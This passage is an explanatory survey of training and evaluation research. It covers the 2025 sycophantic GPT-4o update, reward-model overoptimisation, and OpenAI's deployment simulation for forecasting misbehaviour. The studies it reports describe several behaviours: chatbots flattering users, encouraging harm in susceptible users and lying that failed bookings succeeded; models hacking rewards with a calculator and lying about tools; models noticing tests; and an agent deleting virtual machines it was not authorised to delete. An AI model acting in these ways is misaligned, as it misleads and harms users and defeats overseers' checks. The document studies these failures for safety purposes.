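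*LLM4Cov* (2026) cites work that identified reliance on experts' recorded runs as a central cause of failure in web-browsing agents. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026), a small student model and a stronger teacher each take some of the turns in a programming task, and the student learns what the teacher would do at each point. Students with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters improved consistently on programming tasks outside their training data.

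Correcting delusions also requires an expert who knows the hidden fact and can respond to the learner. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model act on its own choice, then training it on what the expert would have chosen. A fixed log is not enough because, if the model opens box 2 but the recorded expert opened box 1, the log does not show what would have happened next. Similarly, a click log does not show whether people would have clicked an ad they never saw.

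Human experts cannot comment on millions of prefixes, so developers often use a stronger model as the teacher. In ordinary distillation, the student learns from text that the teacher wrote, much as YouTube's recommender learned from the choices of other recommenders. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) derives that, in the worst case, the student's error grows with the square of the text's length, as it does with teacher forcing. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies probabilities for each next token, so the student learns what to do after its own mistakes. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) applies this method to models whose reasoning gets worse when engineers compress their parameters into very few bits.

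On-policy distillation takes more compute because the student has to keep generating text during training, and the extra compute is not always worthwhile. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) combined the skills of several specialised teachers in one student. With careful tuning, training on the teachers' text worked about as well as training on the student's own text. The paper also cites earlier work that found no clear advantage for on-policy distillation when student and teacher started from the same base model. This makes sense if the two models write similar text, because the student's own prefixes then resemble those in its training data. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) proposes methods that reduce exposure bias without generating any text from the student.

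Reinforcement learning does not need a teacher. The model writes complete answers, and training makes the choices in successful answers more probable. The model therefore learns from prefixes it wrote itself, including some where it made a mistake and then corrected it. But it may get only one score for thousands of tokens, and that score has to be reliable, whether it comes from checking the answer or from a reward model.

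In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried to teach self-correction with less computation than reinforcement learning requires. They inserted artificial errors into chains of reasoning and trained models to recognise and fix them, but this did not significantly improve performance, even on simple tasks. When a model did notice one of its own errors, it often made the same mistake again. Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to another distributional shift, because the artificial errors differed from the models' own. They think this helps explain why reinforcement learning has been unusually successful at teaching self-correction.

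Nam and colleagues had more success with planted mistakes when they combined them with reinforcement learning. After three planted mistakes, Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, answered an average of 43% of social reasoning questions correctly across three tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised this to 46%, while reinforcement learning with planted mistakes in the conversation raised it to 63%. But with a newer model, Qwen3-4B, the planted mistakes made almost no difference on tests of logic and science.

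The models in Nam's study also gained little when they had to correct their own mistakes in a live conversation. This agrees with Wu's findings, because the tests with large gains used planted errors like those in training. Training a model to ignore a wrong answer can restore the accuracy it would have had without that answer, but does not help with problems the model could not already solve.

### Removing errors from the prefix

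Engineers can also edit a model's prefix without changing the model. When Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns of a running sum, accuracy improved, and shorter histories worked better. This method suits tasks where the model needs only the latest total. Asking models to check their earlier totals helped Google's Gemma 3 models at first but filled their context sooner, and the Qwen3 thinking models sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

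*Less Context, Better Agents* (2026) reports a similar benefit for an agent that fills in expense forms in Microsoft's business software. The agent did better with only its last five tool calls than with its full history. The paper attributes this to early entries that described the form before later changes. Those entries were correct at the time, so the gain may have come from removing outdated information rather than errors.

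If early details still matter, the model can replace its old text with a summary. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) describes a method for long problems that does this at regular intervals, and reports that the summaries often led a model to start again, try another strategy or check its work. Keeping only the last part of the old reasoning was often not enough for a model to start making progress again on difficult problems. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) adds that the model has to write the summary before its context becomes long enough to impair its reasoning.

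A summary can also preserve a mistake and discard the details that would have exposed it. In Serval's ledger, a summary with the wrong record number would probably have had the same effect as the altered history. The reminders worked because a separate program counted the records and always supplied the right number. A program usually cannot provide the same kind of correction for the claims in an essay.

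## The 2025 GPT-4o update: training a chatbot on users' ratings

A program can't check whether a chatbot has given someone good advice about a quarrel, so developers rely partly on people's ratings of earlier answers. In April 2025, OpenAI added a signal from users' own ratings to the training of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising users when they need correction or criticism.

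### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI trains its chatbots on examples of good answers and then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The relative weights of these signals shape what the model learns. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included fresher data and changes to the model's memory of past conversations.

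Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI added that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, and that memory made the problem worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. A few days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had given a simpler explanation, that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither account includes an experiment that removed one change at a time, so it is unknown how much the ratings contributed.

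The updated GPT-4o validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The newsletter article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats a Bloomberg example in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations. ChatGPT replied, "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew."

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

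### What the tests had shown

Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on stored prompts, generally looked good. In small A/B tests, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, even though its staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

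Outside reporting suggests that OpenAI had a clearer warning. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a syndicated New York Times article, cites four employees who said that users preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The Decoder, summarizing the same reporting, writes that the team responsible for the model's tone found HH sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but that managers prioritized engagement. OpenAI says that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. If this reporting is right, better tests alone would not have prevented the release, because one of the company's own teams had already found the model sycophantic.

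OpenAI said it would in future treat problems with a model's personality, honesty or reliability as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised tests for sycophancy, more weight for hands-on testing, an optional early trial for users, and public notes on each update's known limitations. (In 2026 it published a method for forecasting a new model's behaviour from old conversations.)

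### From ratings to rewards

A logged rating covers only one answer, just as a logged click covers only one ad. Training needs a score for every answer the chatbot might write, so developers commonly fit a reward model to the ratings. If people compared pairs of answers, the reward model gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y) such that

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)])).

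A rater has a 73% chance of preferring an answer that scores one point higher than the alternative, and an 88% chance if it scores two points higher. OpenAI has not described how it converted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of single answers into a reward.

The chatbot's training then maximises

E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the starting model and KL is the average of log(π/π₀) over the new model's answers, a measure of how far it has moved. A higher β allows it to move further. The best policy is

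π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)),

the same exponential weighting that Netflix's researchers applied to logged items.

Suppose a user states a false belief and the starting model agrees 20% of the time. A correction scores one point higher than agreement on the primary signal, but agreement scores 1.5 points higher on users' ratings. If the ratings have weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, agreement's net advantage is g = 2.5w − 1. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(βg). The table uses β = 2.

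| Weight of users' ratings | Advantage of agreeing | Answers that agree after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 | 3% |
| 0.2 | −0.5 | 8% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 20% |
| 0.6 | +0.5 | 40% |
| 0.8 | +1.0 | 65% |

With a weight of 0.2, the combined reward is still higher for the correction, but the trained model agrees more than twice as often as it would without the ratings. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a new signal could weaken a restraint in the way OpenAI described.

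Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved a general version of this result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). They also tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on 30% to 40% of the questions. When they then sampled ordinary replies and kept the highest-scoring one, drawing more samples increased sycophancy on these questions and reduced it on the others.

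Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because that person may share the mistake. This is plausible but untested. It would apply to ChatGPT, where users give thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings to the answers to their own prompts.

### Too much of a good score

A reward model can give bad scores even when the ratings it learned from are sound. It learns from ratings of past answers, but training then moves the chatbot towards answers unlike those, where the scores are least reliable. A click model has a similar problem when it is used to choose ads that the old policy rarely showed.

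Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human ratings were too expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers, then optimised a chatbot against those smaller models. This let them compare each small model's score with the gold score it was supposed to predict.

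The simplest way to optimise is to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score. The distance from the starting model is then d = √KL, where KL = log n − (n − 1)/n. Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

for this method and

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

for reinforcement learning. (Here β is a fitted constant, unrelated to the β above.) The table applies the first formula with the illustrative values α = 0.8 and β = 0.2.

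| Answers generated | Distance d | Gain without the β term | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.60 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.94 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 2.53 | 0.53 |

The first few extra answers bring most of the improvement. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), which is 2 here. Beyond that point, answers get worse as their scores from the small reward model rise. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

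One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, the small model scored "A sponge" highest. Out of 100, it scored a description of a tornado highest. The tornado answer got a much higher score than "A sponge" from the small model but a much lower one from the gold model. Results for a single question are erratic, though, and the small model's top choice out of 30,000 answers had a good gold score again.

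Random error in the scores cannot explain the decline by itself. Suppose the score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Someone who picks high-scoring answers is picking partly for luck, so each extra point of score brings only half a point of quality on average, but quality keeps rising. For quality to fall, the relation between score and quality has to change. Gao and colleagues attribute this mainly to distributional shift. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

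More comparisons and larger reward models reduced the problem. A larger chatbot did not make it worse, and a penalty on KL had much the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues also calculated that, under simplifying assumptions, collecting new ratings and retraining the reward model in k equal stages would add β · d · log k to the gain from reinforcement learning. This is because each reward model scores answers only a short distance from those it was trained on.

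Later work extended these findings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to methods such as DPO, which train on preferences without a separate reward model, so removing that model does not remove the problem. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the safe distance depends on the amount of data. With M comparisons and a limit K on the KL distance, the achievable gain grows roughly as

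√min(log M, K).

The limit should therefore rise with log M. A lower limit wastes some of the data, and a higher one risks over-optimisation. Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. If the gain were proportional to √log M, going from the smallest to the largest of these datasets would raise the maximum gain by only about 40%. The √log M formula fitted very well, but log M fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model, so it is clearer that the gain grows slowly than exactly how it grows. A model again supplied the ratings, and neither study covers cases where ratings differ from what is good for people.

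### Learning whom to flatter

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied that problem before the GPT-4o incident, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had it talk to users simulated by other language models, which also rated the conversations. They trained the chatbot on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, collected new ones with the updated chatbot, and repeated the process. Each round therefore used fresh ratings, which is the remedy for an outdated reward model.

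The chatbot became harmful within a few rounds. In therapy-like conversations, it encouraged drug use, theft or violence when the user wanted approval. It agreed with users' political views, however extreme. When a booking tool failed, it told users the booking had succeeded, because they could not see the error and disliked hearing about one.

In the therapy conversations, Williams and colleagues then made only some users reward harmful encouragement, and gave these users backgrounds that suggested gullibility or dependence on the chatbot. Even when these users made up 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This behaviour gets good ratings from both groups. The chatbot also learned it when the users' descriptions differed in ways that did not hint at gullibility.

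An average over all users hides this behaviour, and a standard test may include no susceptible users. Scores on sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks often did not change after training, including when 2% of users were susceptible.

The researchers tried two kinds of safeguard. First, they added ordinary safety-training data to the training set, but the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations hardly declined, even when this data made up 75% of the total. The chatbot's benchmark scores improved, which made it look safer than it was. Second, they had GPT-4o-mini filter harmful conversations out of the training data, using several sets of instructions. The filter often helped, but no version worked reliably. In the booking task, it stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot instead learned to talk people out of booking, for instance by mentioning bad weather at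 the destination. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter removed most of the harmful examples, but the chatbot learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful. But the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues concede that one of their four settings, in which users enjoyed the harmful action they had been considering, was unrealistic. The experiments show that training on ratings can produce targeted harm, though not how often real users would reward it.

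### Distributional shift or a bad target?

The two explanations call for different remedies. If a reward model misjudges unfamiliar answers, developers can collect ratings of those answers and retrain it. If people give high ratings to answers that harm them, the new ratings will contain the same error.

OpenAI's A/B tests are the best evidence about whether GPT-4o's reward was wrong about what users would like or was a bad target, because people in those tests judged answers that the new version had written. If the reward had been wrong about what users would like, the new version should have done badly. It did well, which points to a bad target. Shapira's and Williams's results also support this reading, since sycophancy increased in both without the reward having to misjudge what raters prefer.

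Distributional shift probably still played a part. OpenAI wrote that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier and had not been a primary focus. This change is a covariate shift, and it made flattery more dangerous in the conversations that the company's tests covered least. The tests also recorded only early reactions from a small number of people, so they could not detect whether users who liked the praise at first might later find it irritating.

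Evidence from ordinary ratings is mixed. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three public collections of human preferences. They took the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer and subtracted the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. A positive number in the table means raters tended to prefer agreement.

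| Dataset | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public site) | +8.6% | +23.4% |
| HH-RLHF (paid raters) | +10.6% | +3.4% |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | +1.5% | −2.3% |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it comes from claims that deserved agreement. Chatbot Arena is the exception, where real users strongly preferred answers that agreed with invalid moral claims. This fits Shapira's conjecture about people who rate answers to their own prompts, although the datasets also differ in their questions and instructions.

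*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) reports an experiment in which about 400 people either discussed policy questions with GPT-5.4-mini or used it to improve an email. Each person used one of four versions that differed only in their system prompts. When the researchers tested these versions on factual questions and argued for wrong answers, the version instructed to be objective stayed correct 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the default and 8.7% for the most sycophantic. Yet participants found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, so training on such ratings would work against accuracy. The openly sycophantic versions had no significant advantage over the default, however, so people may dislike contradiction more than they enjoy extra flattery.

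Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, argue that preference training is not the main source of sycophancy. They tested three small open models on three benchmarks after each stage of training. Most of the sycophancy was already present after the models had been trained on example answers. Preference training raised it in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. However, some of the earlier sycophancy may also have come from preference training, because larger chatbots that had already been through it wrote many of the example answers. The study also did not test training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its results are good evidence that preference training does not cause all sycophancy, but they do not contradict OpenAI's explanation of why one version of GPT-4o was worse than the last.

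### Sycophancy in 2026

Sycophancy remains common in newer models. Without special instructions, GPT-5.4-mini agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one of Naveed and Fain's benchmarks. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the users described deception or illegal acts. In their experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility for their part in a conflict.

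Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a user's profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. Inappropriate agreement also rose in some conversations that used a different person's profile, so the models were not simply adapting to the individual. This is firmer evidence about memory's effect than OpenAI had in 2025.

Exact rates of sycophancy are hard to compare across studies. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports that results depend on whether researchers use a company's app or connect to its model directly. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of one benchmark, cites findings that the same remark produces different amounts of sycophancy when phrased as a question rather than a statement. It also warns that researchers often rely on automated judges that nobody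 has checked against human opinion.

Published advice on training from feedback has become more specific since the incident. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend using a wider range of raters and checking, before training, whether a dataset rewards agreement with invalid claims. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy. In the earlier example with a weight of 0.6, subtracting half a point from every answer that endorsed the false belief would keep agreement at 20%. To apply this penalty, developers would need a program that reliably detects both false beliefs and agreement with them, and the chatbot might learn to exploit the program's errors, as Williams's chatbot did with the filter.

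Replacing human raters with a language model does not reliably fix the problem either. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on scores from an automated judge, instructions that emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony produced about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than instructions that played them down. They had picked values likely to have this effect; randomly chosen values sometimes increased sycophancy and sometimes reduced it.

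OpenAI planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight than immediate reactions. This would penalize flattery that users later regret. It could also reward a chatbot for changing what its users want, the incentive that Krueger and Carroll studied in recommenders. OpenAI does not explain in either of its two accounts how it would distinguish satisfied users from dependent ones.

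## OpenAI's deployment simulation: forecasting a new model from old conversations

After the sycophantic version of GPT-4o passed its release tests in 2025, OpenAI began testing new models on people's past conversations with older ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe this method, which they call deployment simulation, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* and report how well it forecast the behaviour of recent GPT-5 models. Marcus Williams and Micah Carroll, two of the researchers, also worked on the earlier study of chatbots that learned which users to manipulate.

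Ordinary safety tests mostly use prompts that engineers chose because they are difficult. A model that fails 10% of such prompts might fail in one ordinary conversation in a thousand or one in a million, and the test score does not show which. Deployment simulation estimates the rate in ordinary use, in five steps:

1. The team takes a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the old model. For each one, they keep the conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
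2. The new model writes the next answer, in conditions as close as possible to those of the live product.
3. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. The team writes grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, old or new, and then freezes them. The share of new answers that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, the team runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the results with the forecasts.

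### What a conversation log can replay

OpenAI's simulation measures properties of the answer itself, whereas replaying Bing's old auctions could not show how users would react to new pages. A grader can decide whether an answer contains a lie or a threat without knowing what the user did next, so replaying the log produces both the new answer and its score.

Let h be a prefix, a an answer, and g(h, a) a score of 1 if the grader flags the answer and 0 if not. The simulation estimates

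forecast = Σₕ P_old(h) · Σₐ π_new(a | h) · g(h, a),

while the rate after release is

actual rate = Σₕ P_new(h) · Σₐ π_new(a | h) · g(h, a).

The new model chooses the answers in both cases, so its choices don't need importance weights. The formulas differ only in how often each prefix occurs. To correct for that difference, the team would have to weight each prefix by P_new(h)/P_old(h), which depends on how people will talk to a model they have never used.

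Suppose someone asks GPT-5.2 for a letter to their landlord, GPT-5.2 asks for details, and the person supplies them. In the replay, GPT-5.4 receives this whole exchange, even if it would have written the letter immediately. No user reads or replies to its answer. If people would confide in GPT-5.4 more, or push it further after a partial refusal, the simulation contains none of the resulting conversations. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments but found no meaningful improvement in the estimates.

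### The test on GPT-5 models

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all with versions of GPT-5 that reason before they answer. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of the three earlier versions. The conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and the team removed identifying information. The team also left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the results describe only part of ChatGPT's traffic.

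For GPT-5.4, the team used conversations with GPT-5.2 to forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as harassment, and the other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as inventing search results. The team also made forecasts for earlier models after they had been released. GPT-5 graded both the simulated answers and the real ones. If GPT-5 misses some kind of harm, that harm will be missing from both the forecast and the check, so a close match shows only that the team can predict what GPT-5 will flag.

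The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4 as flagged answers per 100,000.

| Category | GPT-5.2's rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
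| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools would have been a valuable warning, since the rate more than tripled. But the simulation forecast a slight fall in emotional reliance, an awkward thing to get wrong after the GPT-4o update, and the rate instead rose two and a half times.

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing test, which uses prompts from real conversations that had made earlier models misbehave. The existing test covers only nine kinds of harmful content. Over three successive releases, there were 13 cases in which the real rate of one of these kinds changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them and the existing test in 7. Three of the existing test's six failures concerned extremism, where every model had passed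 every prompt, so the test predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the existing test in 7 of 10. The simulation still did better, but the number of cases is small, and only four of the original 13 came from the blind forecasts for GPT-5.4.

The forecasts and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, over 60 combinations of category and release. A high correlation is easy to get here, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others and stay that way from one model to the next. In the published figures for GPT-5.4's 20 categories, GPT-5.2's old rates correlate with the real rates almost as well as the forecasts do (about 0.87 compared with about 0.88).

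A forecaster who assumed that nothing would change was therefore hard to beat. The team compared the two by average log loss, as for click models. The simulation had a lower loss in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher. A test of whether it was better overall gave p = 0.66, which is no evidence of an improvement. The result depends heavily on a few categories. The simulation did much better than the no-change forecast on lying about tools and much worse on fabricated facts. These two differences almost exactly cancelled, and calculator hacking accounts for nearly all of the remaining deficit.

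The simulation forecast more accurately than the old rates did in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where accuracy matters most, but in only 3 of the other 9. Looking only at categories that changed favors the simulation, because using the old rates assumes no change. A team also can't know before a release which categories will change that much, so it has to decide whether a forecast increase is real or a fault in the simulation.

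Williams and colleagues made all their forecasts blind, but not all of them before GPT-5.4's release. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026, then improved the simulation and registered a second set on 20 April, when the model was already in use. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April. They then found that they had registered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. This error had made the old rates look like worse predictors than they were, so correcting it weakened the case for the simulation. The team also corrected a mistake in the estimates from the difficult prompts. The simulation still beat those estimates (p = 0.047), but the team does not treat the result as confirmation because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

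### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and OpenAI regards it as a form of reward hacking. When the team later simulated GPT-5.1's release, the automated audit found the behaviour. Old conversations can therefore reveal a fault that the old model did not have, because the new model writes new answers to them. The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. This is encouraging, but calculator hacking is the only new kind on which anyone could test the audit, and it was the most common kind of misaligned behaviour in the study.

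The simulation's worst forecast was also for this behavior. It predicted that GPT-5.4 would do it 1.7 times per 100,000 answers, down from 11.0 for GPT-5.2. An engineer who relied on that forecast would have concluded that the problem was nearly solved, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

### Changed prefixes or an unfaithful test?

A forecast can be wrong because people's conversations have changed, or because the model behaves differently in the test environment than in the live product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again after its release, this time on prefixes from its own real conversations. Write r(5.4 → 5.2) for its simulated rate on GPT-5.2's prefixes, r(5.4 → 5.4) for its simulated rate on its own, and r(5.4) for the real rate. Then

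r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)].

Only the environment differs in the first bracket, and only the prefixes differ in the second. The two errors can partly cancel. If the environment halves a rate and the old prefixes raise it by 50%, the forecast will be only 25% too low.

The largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast in any category would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8 in the 21-fold error for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect that the main cause was software that sampled answers differently from the live product, and they have since changed that software. Tools also cause errors, because a web search may return different results in the test than it did for the user.

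This is good news for OpenAI, since engineers can improve a test environment but can't stop users' behavior from changing. But the comparison covers only one step, from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, within the same chat product and a few months apart, so it provides little evidence about prefixes after a bigger change.

In the typical category, the rates varied more from week to week under one model than they changed when the next model replaced it, although the largest changes came with new models. Updates to system prompts may explain some of the weekly variation. The team had sampled conversations from a long period to get a broad mix, but concluded that using only the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

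### Simulated tools

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, reading files, changing them and contacting other computers. Nobody can restore all of those systems to their state at the time of the original task. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues instead had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex. The simulator could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code from the time of the task, and a database of earlier tool calls and responses. It also had read-only access to network services. If the new model runs the same command as the old one, the simulator can return the same result, including a temporary network failure. If the new model runs a different command,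 the original conversation is less useful, and the simulator has to run the command on the copied code or make up a plausible response.

To measure realism, the team showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this help and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But the team had adjusted the instructions for both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, and a more capable judge might notice more. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which covers safety tests for a later family of models, reports that a newer judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, mistook the simulated version for the real one 42% of the time.

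### Whether models recognise the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the tasks in traditional evaluations. Many of those tasks have obvious signs of being tests, such as exam-style questions.

This advantage may be smaller for newer agents. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% for the original tasks. A mixture of models carried out the original tasks, so some of the difference from them may come from Astra itself. A commenter on a forum post about *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* explained that tool errors and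 other surprises, such as a file that has changed since the model last read it, can prompt this suspicion in real use too.

### A public substitute for private logs

Outsiders cannot repeat OpenAI's main test because its users' conversations are private. Williams and colleagues therefore tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Three GPT-5 models each wrote a new final answer to 100,000 of these conversations. The forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave more, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

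Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, add that GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat at a rate similar to its rate in real use, although the conversations were two to three years old and came from models without that fault. In six categories that they associate with agents, such as lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task, errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. Two-thirds of the WildChat conversations they used had at most two user messages, so the data contain little of the long, tool-heavy work in which such failures arise.

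An outside auditor would also lack the models' private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders read when they look for deception. Without it, the average error in these categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1 in the main study, though the difference was not statistically significant. WildChat also allows comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll had GPT-5.4 judge answers from 15 models from four companies, but warn that it might favour models with rules like its own.

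### From experiment to release decisions

OpenAI used the method before it published the study. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) includes forecasts from GPT-5.4's conversations but describes the process as "still experimental" and sometimes significantly biased. OpenAI never fairly checked those forecasts against GPT-5.5's real rates, because it had since changed the simulation too much for the two to be comparable. This undermines the fifth step, which is supposed to check the forecasts.

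By July, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6, it had changed its forecasting method. It ran both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same old conversations and reported the difference between the two simulations. If the test environment halves the rate for both models, the error cancels, but not if the environment affects one model more than the other. That could happen when the new model relies more on a tool that the simulation handles badly.

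OpenAI also simulated GPT-5.5 on that model's own conversations and compared the simulated rates with the real ones. The typical error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. This shows that the simulated environment had become fairly faithful for most categories, but because the prefixes came from GPT-5.5 itself, it does not test whether old conversations predict new ones. The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol showed no calculator hacking, but this is only weak reassurance after the miss with GPT-5.4.

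The most useful result concerned coding agents. The simulation suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data without permission. OpenAI found an increase of similar size when it monitored employees' use of the model. In one case, a user had authorised the model to delete three virtual machines. The model could not find them, so it deleted three others and may have destroyed unsaved work. Some of the prefixes in this simulation came from employees' conversations with an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which probably made them more like those the final model would receive. A developer can collect such prefixes for other products by letting a small group use a model first.

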